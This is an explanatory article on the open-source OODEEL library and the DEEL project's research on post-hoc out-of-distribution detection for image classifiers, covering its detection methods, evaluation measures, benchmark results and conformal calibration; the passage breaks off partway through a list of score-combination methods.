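# The OODEEL library and the DEEL project's research on out-of-distribution detection

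## What OODEEL is and how it detects unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, which it has learned from labelled examples. It can only choose from that list, so a network trained on handwritten digits will label a photograph of a shoe as one of the ten digits. *PyTorch-OOD* (Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier, 2022) describes deep neural networks as unpredictable on inputs unlike their training data, and sometimes badly wrong with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the answer. OODEEL (also written Oodeel) is an open-source Python library that does this for already trained image classifiers.

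The field takes its name from statistics and treats the training images as a sample from some distribution. A new image from the same distribution is in-distribution (ID), and any other image is out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector computes an OOD score, a single number for each input, because nobody can write down the distribution of, say, all satellite photographs of farmland and check directly whether an image belongs to it. In OODEEL, a higher score always means that the input is more likely OOD. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the classifier's answer or warns the user.

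There are two ways to get such a score out of a classifier. Novello (2024), in *Presentation of OODEEL*, calls the first "OOD detection by design", in which engineers train the network from the start to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The finished model needs no add-on, but this approach requires new, specialised training. OODEEL instead uses post-hoc detection, which adds the detector to a trained model. DEEL's teaching materials define a post-hoc method as one that neither changes the model's weights nor trains an auxiliary model. A firm that has spent months testing a network has an obvious reason to prefer post-hoc detection, since the tested network stays unchanged.

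Novello asks whether this convenience reduces accuracy and answers that it is "not so clear", citing the 2022 edition of OpenOOD, a benchmark of detection methods, for the view that post-hoc methods do at least as well as trained ones. A post-hoc detector doesn't change the network, but its performance still depends partly on how the network was trained. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the benchmark's next edition, reports that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) helps OOD detection.

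### DEEL and the origin of the library

DEEL, short for Dependable and Explainable Learning, is a joint French and Québécois research project on machine learning for critical systems, chiefly in aerospace and transport. It aims to develop software that can pass certification. ANITI (2022), an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, supports the French side together with IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology research institute. In Québec, the aerospace research consortium CRIAQ and Laval University's Institute Intelligence and Data (IID) lead the work, and the data institute IVADO collaborates. According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*, the research began in France in September 2018 and in Québec in May 2019, and OOD detection is one of its five themes. IRT Saint Exupéry reports that the first phase had a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry, and that a second,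 four-year phase began in January 2024. For Québec, IID's *DEEL* lists December 2025 as the end of the first phase and 2026 to 2031 as the second.

Paul Novello of IRT Saint Exupéry created OODEEL to streamline DEEL's own research on post-hoc methods and to get DEEL's industrial partners to adopt them, according to the library's page on PyPI (the public index from which programmers install Python software). Yann Pequignot, Yannick Prudent, Corentin Friedrich and Matthieu Le Goff soon joined him. A French state investment programme funded the work through ANITI.

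The code repository dates from 4 January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and the first PyPI release came out around September that year. In the release notes, which Safety's *Oodeel* reproduces, the team called that version stable but "still beta" because it lacked features they planned to add. By March 2024, Novello was presenting the library as ready for real-world applications. The next two versions mostly added detection methods, one in 0.2.0 and five in 0.3.0. The newest version, 0.4.0, was on PyPI by February 2026 and offers fifteen detection methods. It carries the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. The team describes its philosophy as quality over quantity. The library has a small following, with 56 stars on GitHub in April 2025.

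### One run, from model to decision

DEEL's introductory tutorial, *Getting started*, demonstrates the whole procedure on two standard collections of small greyscale images. MNIST (handwritten digits) serves as the ID data, and Fashion-MNIST (pieces of clothing) serves as the OOD data. The tutorial first trains a small network with five passes through the digits, a step that users who already have a classifier can skip.

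The user then picks a detection method. The tutorial uses the maximum logit score (MLS), one of the simplest. Logits are a classifier's raw outputs, one per class, before the softmax function turns them into values that sum to one. MLS takes the largest logit and flips its sign. If the largest logit is 12 for a clearly written 7 and 5 for a sandal, their scores are −12 and −5, and the sandal's higher score ranks it as more suspicious.

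Two commands do the work. The first, `fit`, attaches the detector to the model. The source code in DEEL's *OOD methods* shows what happens inside:

1. The library identifies whether the model belongs to TensorFlow or PyTorch, two widely used software frameworks for neural networks, and loads the matching code.
2. It checks whether the chosen method needs ID data. If it does and the user has supplied none, the run stops with an error.
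3. It builds a feature extractor, a wrapper that records the outputs of chosen layers while an image passes through the network. For methods that work on inner layers the user has to name the layers, because the library does not guess.
4. If the user has supplied ID data, the detector calibrates itself on them.

MLS skips the last step because it needs only the logits. A method that measures how far a new image is from the training images must first record where those images lie. Fitting can therefore take almost no computation or require a pass over a whole dataset, but it does not retrain the classifier in either case.

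The second command, `score`, takes a batch of images or a whole dataset and returns a numerical score for each image. It also returns a dictionary containing the logits and, if the dataset has them, the true labels. The user thus gets both the classifier's predictions and the out-of-distribution scores from one call.

The user chooses the threshold. In the tutorial it is −7.5, which, according to a comment in the code, the programmer chose by eye from a plot of the scores for both the digits and the clothes. In operation, nobody has a labelled sample of the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive, so an engineer would more likely set the threshold from ID data alone, for example at the level that rejects 1% of familiar images. The engineer would then not know in advance how many unfamiliar images the threshold catches.

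A user can also call a detector directly, as in `mls(images)`. DEEL documents this call as taking a threshold and returning an array of zeros (ID) and ones (OOD), but the code accepts no threshold. It passes the images to `score` and returns the scores and the dictionary. An alarm written to sound when the result equals 1 would therefore never sound. Anyone building a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs or predictions during operation, has to write the comparison with the threshold separately.

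### AUROC and FPR95

Each threshold gives a different mix of missed OOD inputs and false alarms, so researchers usually judge a detector by measures that do not depend on one hand-picked threshold. Two such measures are common in the literature, and a small example can define both. Suppose a detector gives four ID images the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD images the scores 4, 7, 8 and 9.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one OOD image and one ID image. The OOD images with scores 7, 8 and 9 each score higher than all four ID images, which accounts for 12 pairs. The OOD image with score 4 is higher than three ID images but lower than the one with score 6. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, giving an AUROC of about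 0.94. A detector that assigned scores at random would get 0.5, and one that scored every ID image above every OOD image would get 0.

FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Lower is better. Catching three of the four OOD images would be only 75%, so the threshold has to drop to just below 4 to catch them all. The ID image with score 6 is then wrongly flagged, and FPR95 is 1 in 4, or 0.25. A threshold of 6.5 would cause no false alarms but would miss one OOD image. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a miss and a false alarm are, which neither measure takes into account.

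The tutorial's results show that a score can rank images well and still misclassify many of them if the threshold is poorly chosen. On digits against clothes, MLS reaches an AUROC of 0.992 and an FPR95 of 0.028, but the tutorial's threshold of −7.5, chosen by eye, sorts only 87.3% of the images correctly. The threshold used to compute FPR95 catches 95% of the clothes and accepts about 97% of the digits. Since both test sets contain 10,000 images, that threshold would have sorted about 96% correctly, nearly nine percentage points more. The tutorial also runs a close relative of MLS that uses the largest softmax value instead of the largest logit. It ranks the images slightly less well (AUROC 0.985, FPR95 0.057) but sorts 94.6% correctly because its hand-picked threshold was better.

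The two measures can also give different impressions of the same detector. A second exercise in the tutorial uses a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and treats 5 to 9 as OOD. MLS still has an AUROC of 0.931, which seems good, but its FPR95 is 0.404, meaning that a user would have to reject 40% of the familiar digits to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

### How OODEEL compares with other libraries

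Other libraries for out-of-distribution detection existed before OODEEL. In March 2024, Novello compared OODEEL with three other libraries in a table, which is DEEL's own assessment of its competitors. In the table, "API" means the programming interface.

| | PyOD ("not deep") | OpenOOD | PyTorch-OOD | OODEEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers post-hoc methods | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Offers training-based methods | no | yes | yes | no |
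| Has a simple API | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Works with TensorFlow models | no | no | no | yes |
| Works with PyTorch models | no | yes | yes | yes |

The PyOD column is the most out of date, because "not deep" no longer describes the library. Version 3.6.9, from late 2026, lists 61 detectors, ten of them under neural networks, and handles images by passing them through large pretrained models and looking for outliers in the result. Novello's slides also call PyOD mostly "model agnostic", and this more basic difference remains. PyOD's detectors look for data points that do not fit a dataset, whereas OODEEL's look for inputs that do not fit the data a particular classifier was trained on. PyOD's list includes none of the methods that use a classifier's logits. It does accept a user's own function for turning images into vectors, so an engineer could probably feed it a classifier's inner features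 and get something close to OODEEL's distance-based methods, but would have to write more of the connecting code.

The "no" under OpenOOD's simple API was open to dispute when Novello wrote it. *OpenOOD v1.5* had introduced an evaluator the year before that runs in a few lines of code, and OpenOOD's repository now offers installation with a single command. Novello's description of OpenOOD as more benchmarking software than library is more convincing. The evaluator is designed to measure methods and rank them on a public leaderboard, which is a different task from scoring images from a factory camera, even if much of the code could be used for both.

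PyTorch-OOD is the closest rival, and the table's comparison with it is accurate but slightly too favourable to OODEEL. Version 0.3.0 of pytorch-ood lists thirty detectors, including all fifteen of OODEEL's except SCALE, which dates from 2024. In both libraries, higher scores indicate outliers, and the interface has two steps, an optional fit followed by a prediction. PyTorch-OOD also supplies training objectives for building detection into a model, and its examples include text and image segmentation (labelling every pixel in an image). It doesn't support TensorFlow, so OODEEL is the better choice for a company whose models are in TensorFlow. A PyTorch user has less reason to choose OODEEL, unless they prefer a smaller code base.

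### Image classifiers only

OODEEL works on image classifiers. The development roadmap on its PyPI page still lists object detection, segmentation and language processing as planned. This limits its use in aviation, because a camera system that helps an aircraft land has to locate the runway in the image, and a classifier only labels the image as a whole.

Novello had nevertheless tried object detection by March 2024, on LARD, DEEL's collection of more than 17,000 synthetic and 1,800 real images of runways seen from a landing aircraft. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and classifies the box, so unfamiliarity has to be judged for each box rather than for the whole image. Novello wrote a new detector class that inherits from one of OODEEL's built-in ones and replaces a few of its functions. The class scores each box from the network's internal representation of it,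 and Novello used the scores to filter out suspicious boxes. The library's design made the experiment short, but anyone repeating it has to decide what "out-of-distribution" means for a box and then write the class.

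## What the library's detection methods compute

Twelve of the fifteen methods on Oodeel's PyPI page compute an OOD score. The other three, ReAct, ASH and SCALE, change the activations inside the network so that another method's score works better. The twelve scores differ mainly in which part of the network they use. Six use only the classifier's outputs, five use the features of an inner layer, and ViM uses both.

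### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The oldest method on the list, from 2017, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is related to MLS but uses the largest softmax value. It rests on the assumption that unfamiliar images produce less decisive outputs. OODEEL provides MSP as a setting of MLS, not as a separate class.

Softmax discards information that could help detect out-of-distribution inputs. It depends only on the differences between logits, so if a three-class network produces the logits (5, 1, 0) for one image and (10, 6, 5) for another, both images get the same softmax values. The formulas in the table follow DEEL's source code, with l for the logits and p for the softmax values. The ODIN row leaves out that method's change to the image.

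| Method | OOD score | Logits (5, 1, 0) | Logits (10, 6, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −max p | −0.976 | −0.976 |
| MLS | −max l | −5 | −10 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(l) | −5.02 | −10.02 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| GEN | Σ (p(1 − p))^0.1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| ODIN | −max softmax(l / 1000) | −0.3343 | −0.3343 |

Only MLS and Energy separate the two images. Both rely on familiar images producing larger logits, and they usually rank images almost identically. The log-sum-exp in the Energy score is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.3 for ten classes. *Catalyst* (2026) traces the Energy score to the discovery that networks often give overconfident softmax values to images that look nothing like the training data.

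Entropy uses all the softmax values. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. GEN, short for generalized entropy, gives much more weight to unlikely classes. A class with a probability of 0.001 adds about 0.007 to the entropy but about 0.5 to the GEN score. For networks with more than 100 classes, GEN counts only the 100 largest softmax values.

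The entropy code takes the logarithm of every softmax value without guarding against zero. If one logit is about 100 or more below the largest, its softmax value rounds to zero and the image's score becomes "not a number". Comparing that score with any threshold returns false, so a monitor that rejects images scoring above the threshold would accept the image.

ODIN makes two changes to MSP. First, it divides the logits by a temperature of 1,000 before the softmax, because ordinary softmax values cluster just below 1 for confident predictions. At such a high temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on how far the largest logit lies above the average logit, a gap of 3 for both images in the table. Second, it computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image's pixels and shifts each pixel by 0.014 in the direction that makes the predicted class more probable.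 This is meant to raise the classifier's confidence more for familiar images. The shift is 1.4% of the pixel range if the user has scaled the pixels from 0 to 1, but it is negligible if they run from 0 to 255.

None of the six methods needs ID data or a choice of layer. ODIN needs gradients, and its code runs three forward passes and one backward pass per image, whereas MLS needs a single forward pass.

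Output-based scores should fail whenever the classifier is uncertain about a familiar image or confident about an unfamiliar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes both cases. A familiar image may be ambiguous between two classes, which produces a false alarm. An unfamiliar image may share the features the network uses to tell its classes apart, so a classifier of cats and dogs can label an aeroplane with high confidence and the detector misses it.

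### Scores from inner features

The features of an image are the activations of an inner layer, usually the penultimate one, just before the logits. Mahalanobis, RMDS, DKNN, SHE and Gram compare a new image's features with those of the training images. All five need the user to name a layer and need ID images for fitting, and all except DKNN also need those images' class labels.

Mahalanobis computes the average feature vector of each class, μ, and one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how features typically vary around their class average. For a new feature vector h, the score is half the squared distance to the nearest class average:

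score = min over classes of ½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to displacements in directions where the training features vary little. RMDS, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance, which it computes in the same way from the average and covariance of all training features, regardless of class.

An example with two equally large classes, whose averages are (−4, 0) and (4, 0), shows how much the subtraction changes. Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 9 and the second 1. Across all the data, the variances are 25 and 1.

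| Features of the new image | Position | Mahalanobis | RMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | At the centre of a class | 0 | −0.32 |
| (0, 0) | Midway between the classes | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (4, 3) | Far out in the second feature | 4.5 | −0.32 |

Mahalanobis ranks the image at (4, 3) as by far the most anomalous. RMDS gives it the same score as a perfectly typical member of the class, because the second feature does not distinguish the classes and its contribution cancels out. RMDS should therefore do better than Mahalanobis when such features are only noise, and worse when they distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

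DKNN (deep nearest neighbours) makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It rescales every feature vector to length 1, stores the vectors of all the fitting images and scores a new image by the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored vector. The documentation gives the default k as 1, but the code uses 50. If a class has fewer than 50 fitting images, the 50 nearest neighbours must include images from other classes, so even typical images of the rare class may look out-of-distribution. DKNN also has to keep all these vectors in memory, which takes about 100 megabytes for 50,000 images with 512 features each.

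SHE uses a simplified form of an energy from the theory of Hopfield networks, a model of associative memory. It stores one average pattern per class, computed only from images that the network classifies correctly. The score is the negative of the largest dot product between the new features and these patterns. Doubling the length of a feature vector doubles its dot products, so strong activation counts as a sign of familiarity in SHE, whereas DKNN's rescaling removes the effect of length. OODEEL's version can also add up the results of several layers.

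Gram measures which channels of a layer respond together. It raises the channels' responses to powers from 1 to 5, multiplies them in pairs and adds up the products for each channel. During fitting, it records the usual range of these sums for each class. The score measures how far a new image's sums fall outside the range for its predicted class. The original method uses the smallest and largest sums in the training data as the limits of the range, but DEEL's developers found that this often gave scores of zero. The range widens as the dataset grows, until hardly any image falls outside it, whether or not the image resembles the training data. OODEEL uses the 1st and 99th percentiles instead, which improved results in the developers' experiments.

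By default, Mahalanobis, RMDS and SHE alter each image with a gradient step, as ODIN does. For Mahalanobis and RMDS, the step size is 0.002 in the code but 0.02 in the documentation, and the step moves the image's features towards the nearest class. The documentation describes SHE's step as working the same way, but the code moves the image away from the stored patterns. For all four methods, `score` returns logits for the altered image, so a user who wants the classifier's normal prediction needs to run the original image separately.

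Feature-based scores cannot detect a difference that the network never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

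Irrelevant features also weaken the Mahalanobis method. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and computed the distance using only the components that best detected a given OOD dataset. This raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But components chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a user could not pick them in advance.

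The dog experiment proves that these methods cannot detect some unfamiliar images, but it does not show how common such images are in a given application. On DEEL's images of circuit-board components, Novello reported a perfect AUROC of 1.0 for Mahalanobis, while MLS scored 0.356, which is worse than chance.

### ViM, which uses features and logits

An image that one score misses may stand out on another. In a comparison of 28 scores, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, found that several capture complementary information. ViM (virtual-logit matching) builds such a combination into a single score. Its fitting has three steps:

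1. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, keeping enough of them to account for 99% of the variance.
2. For each training image, it measures r, the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside these directions.
3. It picks a scaling factor α so that αr is, on average, as large as the training images' largest logit.

The score of a new image is αr − log Σ exp(l), which is the Energy score plus a penalty for features in unusual directions. The name comes from treating αr as the logit of an extra class, "none of the above". If an image has the logits (10, 6, 5), the extra class gets a softmax value of about 12% when αr is 8 and about 88% when αr is 12. This value always rises with the score, so both rank images in the same order.

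ViM needs ID images but neither labels nor gradients. With the default settings, the user has to choose the penultimate layer because ViM computes its reference point from the weights of the next layer. ViM is most sensitive in directions where the training features barely vary, including some that RMDS cancels out. It will probably miss an unfamiliar image whose features stay within the main directions and whose logits are large. Li and colleagues point out that neither ViM nor RMDS solves the problem of irrelevant features, since both learn what is normal from ID data alone.

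### ReAct, ASH and SCALE

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the penultimate activations, and the network then computes new logits from them. In OODEEL, all three are options on MLS (including its MSP setting), Energy, Entropy, GEN and ODIN. The library raises an error if a user turns on two of these three options at once.

ReAct finds the 80th percentile of the activations on ID data and lowers any higher activation to that value. It therefore requires ID images even when the underlying score does not. The method helps if unfamiliar images produce unusually high activations, because it then reduces their activations more than those of familiar images. In DEEL's *ReAct method*, which again tests the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, ReAct reduced the FPR95 of MLS from 0.395 to 0.172.

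ASH and SCALE need no ID data, because they work from the activations of each image separately. Both multiply the activations by

s = exp(sum of all activations / sum of the highest activations)

where "highest" means above the image's own 90th percentile for ASH and above its 85th for SCALE. ASH also sets the remaining activations to zero, while SCALE keeps them. Suppose an image's activations add up to 10. If the highest ones account for 5 of this, the factor is e², or about 7. If they account for only 2.5, it is e⁴, or about 55. A larger factor generally means larger logits and a lower OOD score, so both methods depend on familiar images spreading their activation more evenly than unfamiliar ones do.

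*Scaling for Training Time and Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, which introduced SCALE in 2024, attributes all of ASH's benefit to the scaling and finds the zeroing harmful. SCALE also has the practical advantage of leaving the classifier's answers almost unchanged, because multiplying every activation by the same positive number keeps the classes in the same order, apart from the effect of the constants that the last layer adds. *AdaSCALE* (2025) identifies the use of the same percentile for every image as a remaining limitation.

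ASH and SCALE can perform very badly on some networks. DEEL's *ASH method* tests ASH on distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, where it cut the FPR95 of Energy from 0.188 to 0.087. DEEL's developers took the network for this test from the ASH researchers' own repository. They avoided the small ResNet20 they used for other methods because its results with ASH were "disastrous". DEEL's *SCALE method* uses the same two datasets but a different network, and SCALE reduced the FPR95 of Energy from 0.207 to 0.132.

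*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) tested ASH on two vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. ASH's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.53, close to chance. This is likely because a transformer's activations can be negative, in which case the ratio of sums no longer measures how evenly the activation is spread.

### GROOD, a gradient-based detector from Québec

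*GROOD* (gradient-aware out-of-distribution detection) comes mainly from DEEL's Québec side, though Pequignot and Novello of the OODEEL team are among its authors. The method also starts from features, but it measures how strongly an image would pull on an artificial reference point for unfamiliar data. It works as follows:

1. It averages the features of each class to get one prototype per class.
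2. It builds an OOD prototype. For each training image, it mixes the activations of an early layer half and half with the average activations of the second most likely class, passes the mixture through the rest of the network and averages the resulting features.
3. For a new image with features h, it measures the distance to every prototype and applies softmax to the negative distances. This gives a probability, p, that the image belongs to the OOD prototype.
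4. It computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the OOD prototype. This gradient is a vector of length p that points from the OOD prototype towards h.
5. The OOD score is the distance from this vector to the nearest one among the training images.

Familiar images lie close to a class prototype, so p is small and their vectors are short. An unfamiliar image should produce a longer vector or one that points in an unusual direction. GROOD computes the gradient with a simple formula, so it needs no backward pass through the network. It needs labelled ID images and access to an early layer and the penultimate layer.

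ElAraby and colleagues compared GROOD with eighteen other methods under the rules of OpenOOD v1.5. On near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, GROOD had the highest AUROC for CIFAR-10 (91.2%) and ImageNet (78.9%). Its ImageNet lead over the next method was only 0.3 percentage points and was measured on a single network. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC was 78.9%, below plain MSP's 80.3%. On the two transformers, it scored about 76% on near-OOD data, much higher than ASH.

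The length of the vector accounts for most of the result. On CIFAR-10, a score based on length alone reached 89.4% on near-OOD data, so the direction and the nearest-neighbour search added less than two points. The position of the OOD prototype matters more. When ElAraby and colleagues built the prototype from 100 images of the OOD dataset they were testing, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose to 91.0%, but users would not have such images in advance. The researchers also expect GROOD to do worse when classes do not form tight clusters.

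OODEEL does not include GROOD. The method appears in neither the list of methods nor the documented detector source code, and ElAraby and colleagues published their code in a separate repository.

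## How the methods are benchmarked and what DEEL found

To test a detector, researchers need images they know are unfamiliar to the classifier. Novello describes two common ways of getting them. A dataset-wise test uses one dataset as ID data and another as OOD data, like the digits and clothes in DEEL's tutorial. In a class-wise test, researchers train the classifier on some classes of a dataset, such as the digits 0 to 4, and treat the remaining classes, 5 to 9, as OOD. OODEEL's PyPI page gives code for both designs. The library also includes training functions, because a class-wise test needs a new network for each choice of classes.

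Dataset-wise tests can be too easy, because two image collections often differ in ways unrelated to their content. *OpenOOD v1.5* left out two OOD datasets from earlier research because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial. Datasets can also overlap, so it removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes, whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. In a class-wise test, all the images come from the same source, so detectors have to rely on content. But splitting the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into six and four creates a much smaller problem than most real applications do.

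### What OpenOOD measures

DEEL's researchers ran their largest comparisons on OpenOOD, a dataset-wise benchmark. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, and the far-OOD group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that OpenOOD's developers could not easily say which other images resemble them, so they put the datasets that were harder for detectors in the near-OOD group and the easier ones in the far-OOD group. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore low partly because the developers chose hard datasets for that group.

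Novello concluded from the 2022 edition of OpenOOD that post-hoc methods do at least as well as trained ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* supports this only for large datasets. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, the best method that changes the training without using OOD images reached an AUROC of 92.7%, against 90.6% for the best post-hoc method. On ImageNet, post-hoc methods did better, with 78.2% against 76.5%.

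In these standard tests, only new kinds of content count as OOD. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a dog classifier should ideally accept it and label it correctly. *OpenOOD v1.5* adds a "full-spectrum" test in which corrupted and restyled images of known classes count as ID, and all current methods performed much worse on it. A detector that scores well on the standard tests may therefore raise many false alarms when the lighting or the camera changes.

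### Rankings that reverse

DEEL's own image collections produced very different rankings from OpenOOD. Novello took 10,000 images of electronic components on circuit boards, trained a small network on 20 of the 27 classes and used the other seven as OOD data. In a second test, using the EuroSAT collection of satellite images, Novello trained the same type of network on rural land and tested it on highways as near-OOD data. The CIFAR-100 column comes from Novello and colleagues' comparison of 28 scores. All figures are AUROC percentages from OODEEL.

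| Method | Circuit boards | EuroSAT, highways | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 100.0 | – | 60.0 |
| DKNN | 99.99 | 91.8 | 79.7 |
| ViM | 99.2 | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| ODIN | 53.8 | – | 76.2 |
| MLS | 35.6 | 87.2 | 80.2 |
| Energy | 34.5 | 87.2 | 80.2 |

On the circuit boards, the network tended to produce larger logits for unknown components than for known ones, so MLS and Energy rated the unknown ones as more familiar. A factory using MLS would have to reject 95% of the known components to catch 95% of the unknown ones. But the test covered only one network and one arbitrary choice of classes, and Mahalanobis may have done so well just because the seven unknown classes looked very different from the others.

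On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis nearly failed to detect near-OOD data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) reported a score of 58.8% for it, against 80.4% for MSP. The averages over three training runs in *OpenOOD v1.5* are within 0.2 points of both figures. RMDS, which cancels out features irrelevant to the classes, reached 79.7% in OODEEL, so such features probably caused most of Mahalanobis's low score.

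The methods that reshape activations are even less consistent. On far-OOD data, Energy with SCALE was the best of the 28 scores for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with 93.0%, but it scored 47.6% for CIFAR-10, slightly worse than chance.

The same method can give very different results in two libraries. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, Gram scored 93.2% in OODEEL and 71.7% in OpenOOD. OODEEL's use of percentiles probably explains much of the gap. On near-OOD data, however, Energy with ASH scored 26.9% in OODEEL, while OpenOOD reports 75.3% for ASH. Both libraries used the same type of network, and the DEEL team had downloaded theirs from OpenOOD. One possible reason for the ASH gap is that OpenOOD searches for good settings on its validation images. A published AUROC therefore depends on the implementation and its settings as well as the method.

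More recent research has not found a winner either. *MOOD* (2026) describes a consensus in the image literature that no detector dominates and that rankings depend on the dataset, the network and the type of shift. It tested post-hoc detectors on networks that predict material properties, and none averaged an AUROC above 0.55 with any network design. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) points out that many earlier studies changed the network design or the ID dataset, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of training. The table above has the same problem, since its columns differ in more than the images.

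Users therefore have to compare the methods on their own data. deel-ai's *OODeel Benchmark*, a companion tool to the library, automates this by running every chosen combination of dataset, network, layer and detector setting. Besides AUROC, it records the share of OOD images caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of ID images. This measure is closer than FPR95 to how an engineer would choose a threshold.

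### Detecting the classifier's own errors

A classifier also makes mistakes on images similar to its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which lists OODEEL among the available toolkits, uses the term out-of-model-scope (OMS) for inputs on which a particular model fails, whatever their distribution. Novello tested whether an OOD score could find such inputs, using a network trained on all ten EuroSAT classes that classified 97.6% of the test images correctly. Novello treated the correctly classified images as ID and the misclassified ones as OOD.

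ViM reached an AUROC of 0.893. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the correctly classified images, it caught 34.9% of the errors. In a batch of 10,000 images, the network would misclassify about 240. ViM would flag 84 of these errors and 488 correct answers, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. The images it did not flag would still include 156 errors, an error rate of about 1.7%, compared with 2.4% for the whole batch.

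This is a real improvement, but the accepted answers are still far from safe to rely on. Novello reported the result only for ViM, so it is unclear whether a simpler score such as MSP would have done as well.

### How far a finite test set can mislead

Every threshold and AUROC comes from a limited number of images. If an engineer sets a threshold that rejects 10% of a calibration set (ID images reserved for this purpose), the false-alarm rate on future ID images will be near 10%, but it could be higher or lower depending on which images were in the set.

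In their paper on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs, Novello and colleagues apply a known result about this variation. With n calibration images and a nominal rate τ, the true rate follows a Beta distribution:

true rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)τ rounded down

For a nominal rate of 10%, the standard deviation is about 0.003 with 10,000 calibration images and about 0.03 with 100, so an engineer with 100 images could easily end up with a true rate of 13%. The researchers checked the formula on about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They drew 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images and estimated the true rate for each set on the remaining images. The estimated rates closely matched the predicted distribution.

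The method turns each OOD score into a p-value, which is low when few familiar images look as unusual as the new one:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Equation 3 of the paper reverses the inequality, so it counts the calibration scores that are no higher than the new image's. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it contradicts the paper's definition of the false-alarm rate in equation 9. If a new image scores higher than all nine images in a calibration set, the correct p-value is 0.1, but the printed formula gives 1, so a program using it would treat the most suspicious image as the most normal.

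To get a cautious AUROC, the researchers raise every measured false-alarm rate enough that, with 99% probability, the true rate is no higher than the corrected one at any threshold. The AUROC computed from the corrected rates is the "conformal AUROC". On OpenOOD, the correction usually lowers AUROC by one to two points. For DKNN on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, it falls from 90.7% to 89.7%, and for MSP on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, it falls from 80.4% to 78.9%. The drop can be much larger elsewhere. On a fraud dataset from ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection, one detector's AUROC fell from 91% to 63%, even though the researchers required only 95% probability.

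The correction hardly changes the order of similar methods because it lowers their scores by similar amounts, even though a point or two is more than the margin by which new methods often win. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, MLS is the best of the 18 methods both before and after the correction. Conformal AUROC gives a safer estimate of how well one detector performs, but it does not test whether one detector is really better than another.

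The guarantee covers only false alarms on ID data. The share of OOD images that a detector catches is still estimated directly from the test sample, and no correction can determine how well that sample represents the unfamiliar images the detector will receive in use. The guarantee also assumes that future ID images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which may stop being true as a camera ages.

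The paper also uses OOD scores to improve conformal prediction. A conformal classifier returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, and smaller sets are more useful. It adapts several of OODEEL's scores to build such sets for CIFAR-10. At a probability of 99.5%, the sets contained 1.85 classes on average with Mahalanobis, 2.44 with ordinary softmax values, and 9.57 out of ten with Gram. At 95%, Mahalanobis no longer had an advantage over softmax (1.04 classes against 1.03).

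### Combining several scores

The 28 scores that Novello and colleagues compared include pairings with ReAct, ASH or SCALE. Because several of the 28 complement each other, the researchers tested four ways of combining them:

- **Majority vote.** Each detector gets a threshold with the same false-alarm rate. The system flags an image if at least half of the detectors do.
- **Empirical distribution.** The combined score is the share of calibration images that score no higher than the new image on every detector.
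- **Copulas.** This method estimates the same share with a formula that can model how the scores depend on each other.
- **Center-outward quantiles.** This method maps the calibration images' scores onto nested spheres. A new image's combined score depends on how far out the most similar calibration images lie.

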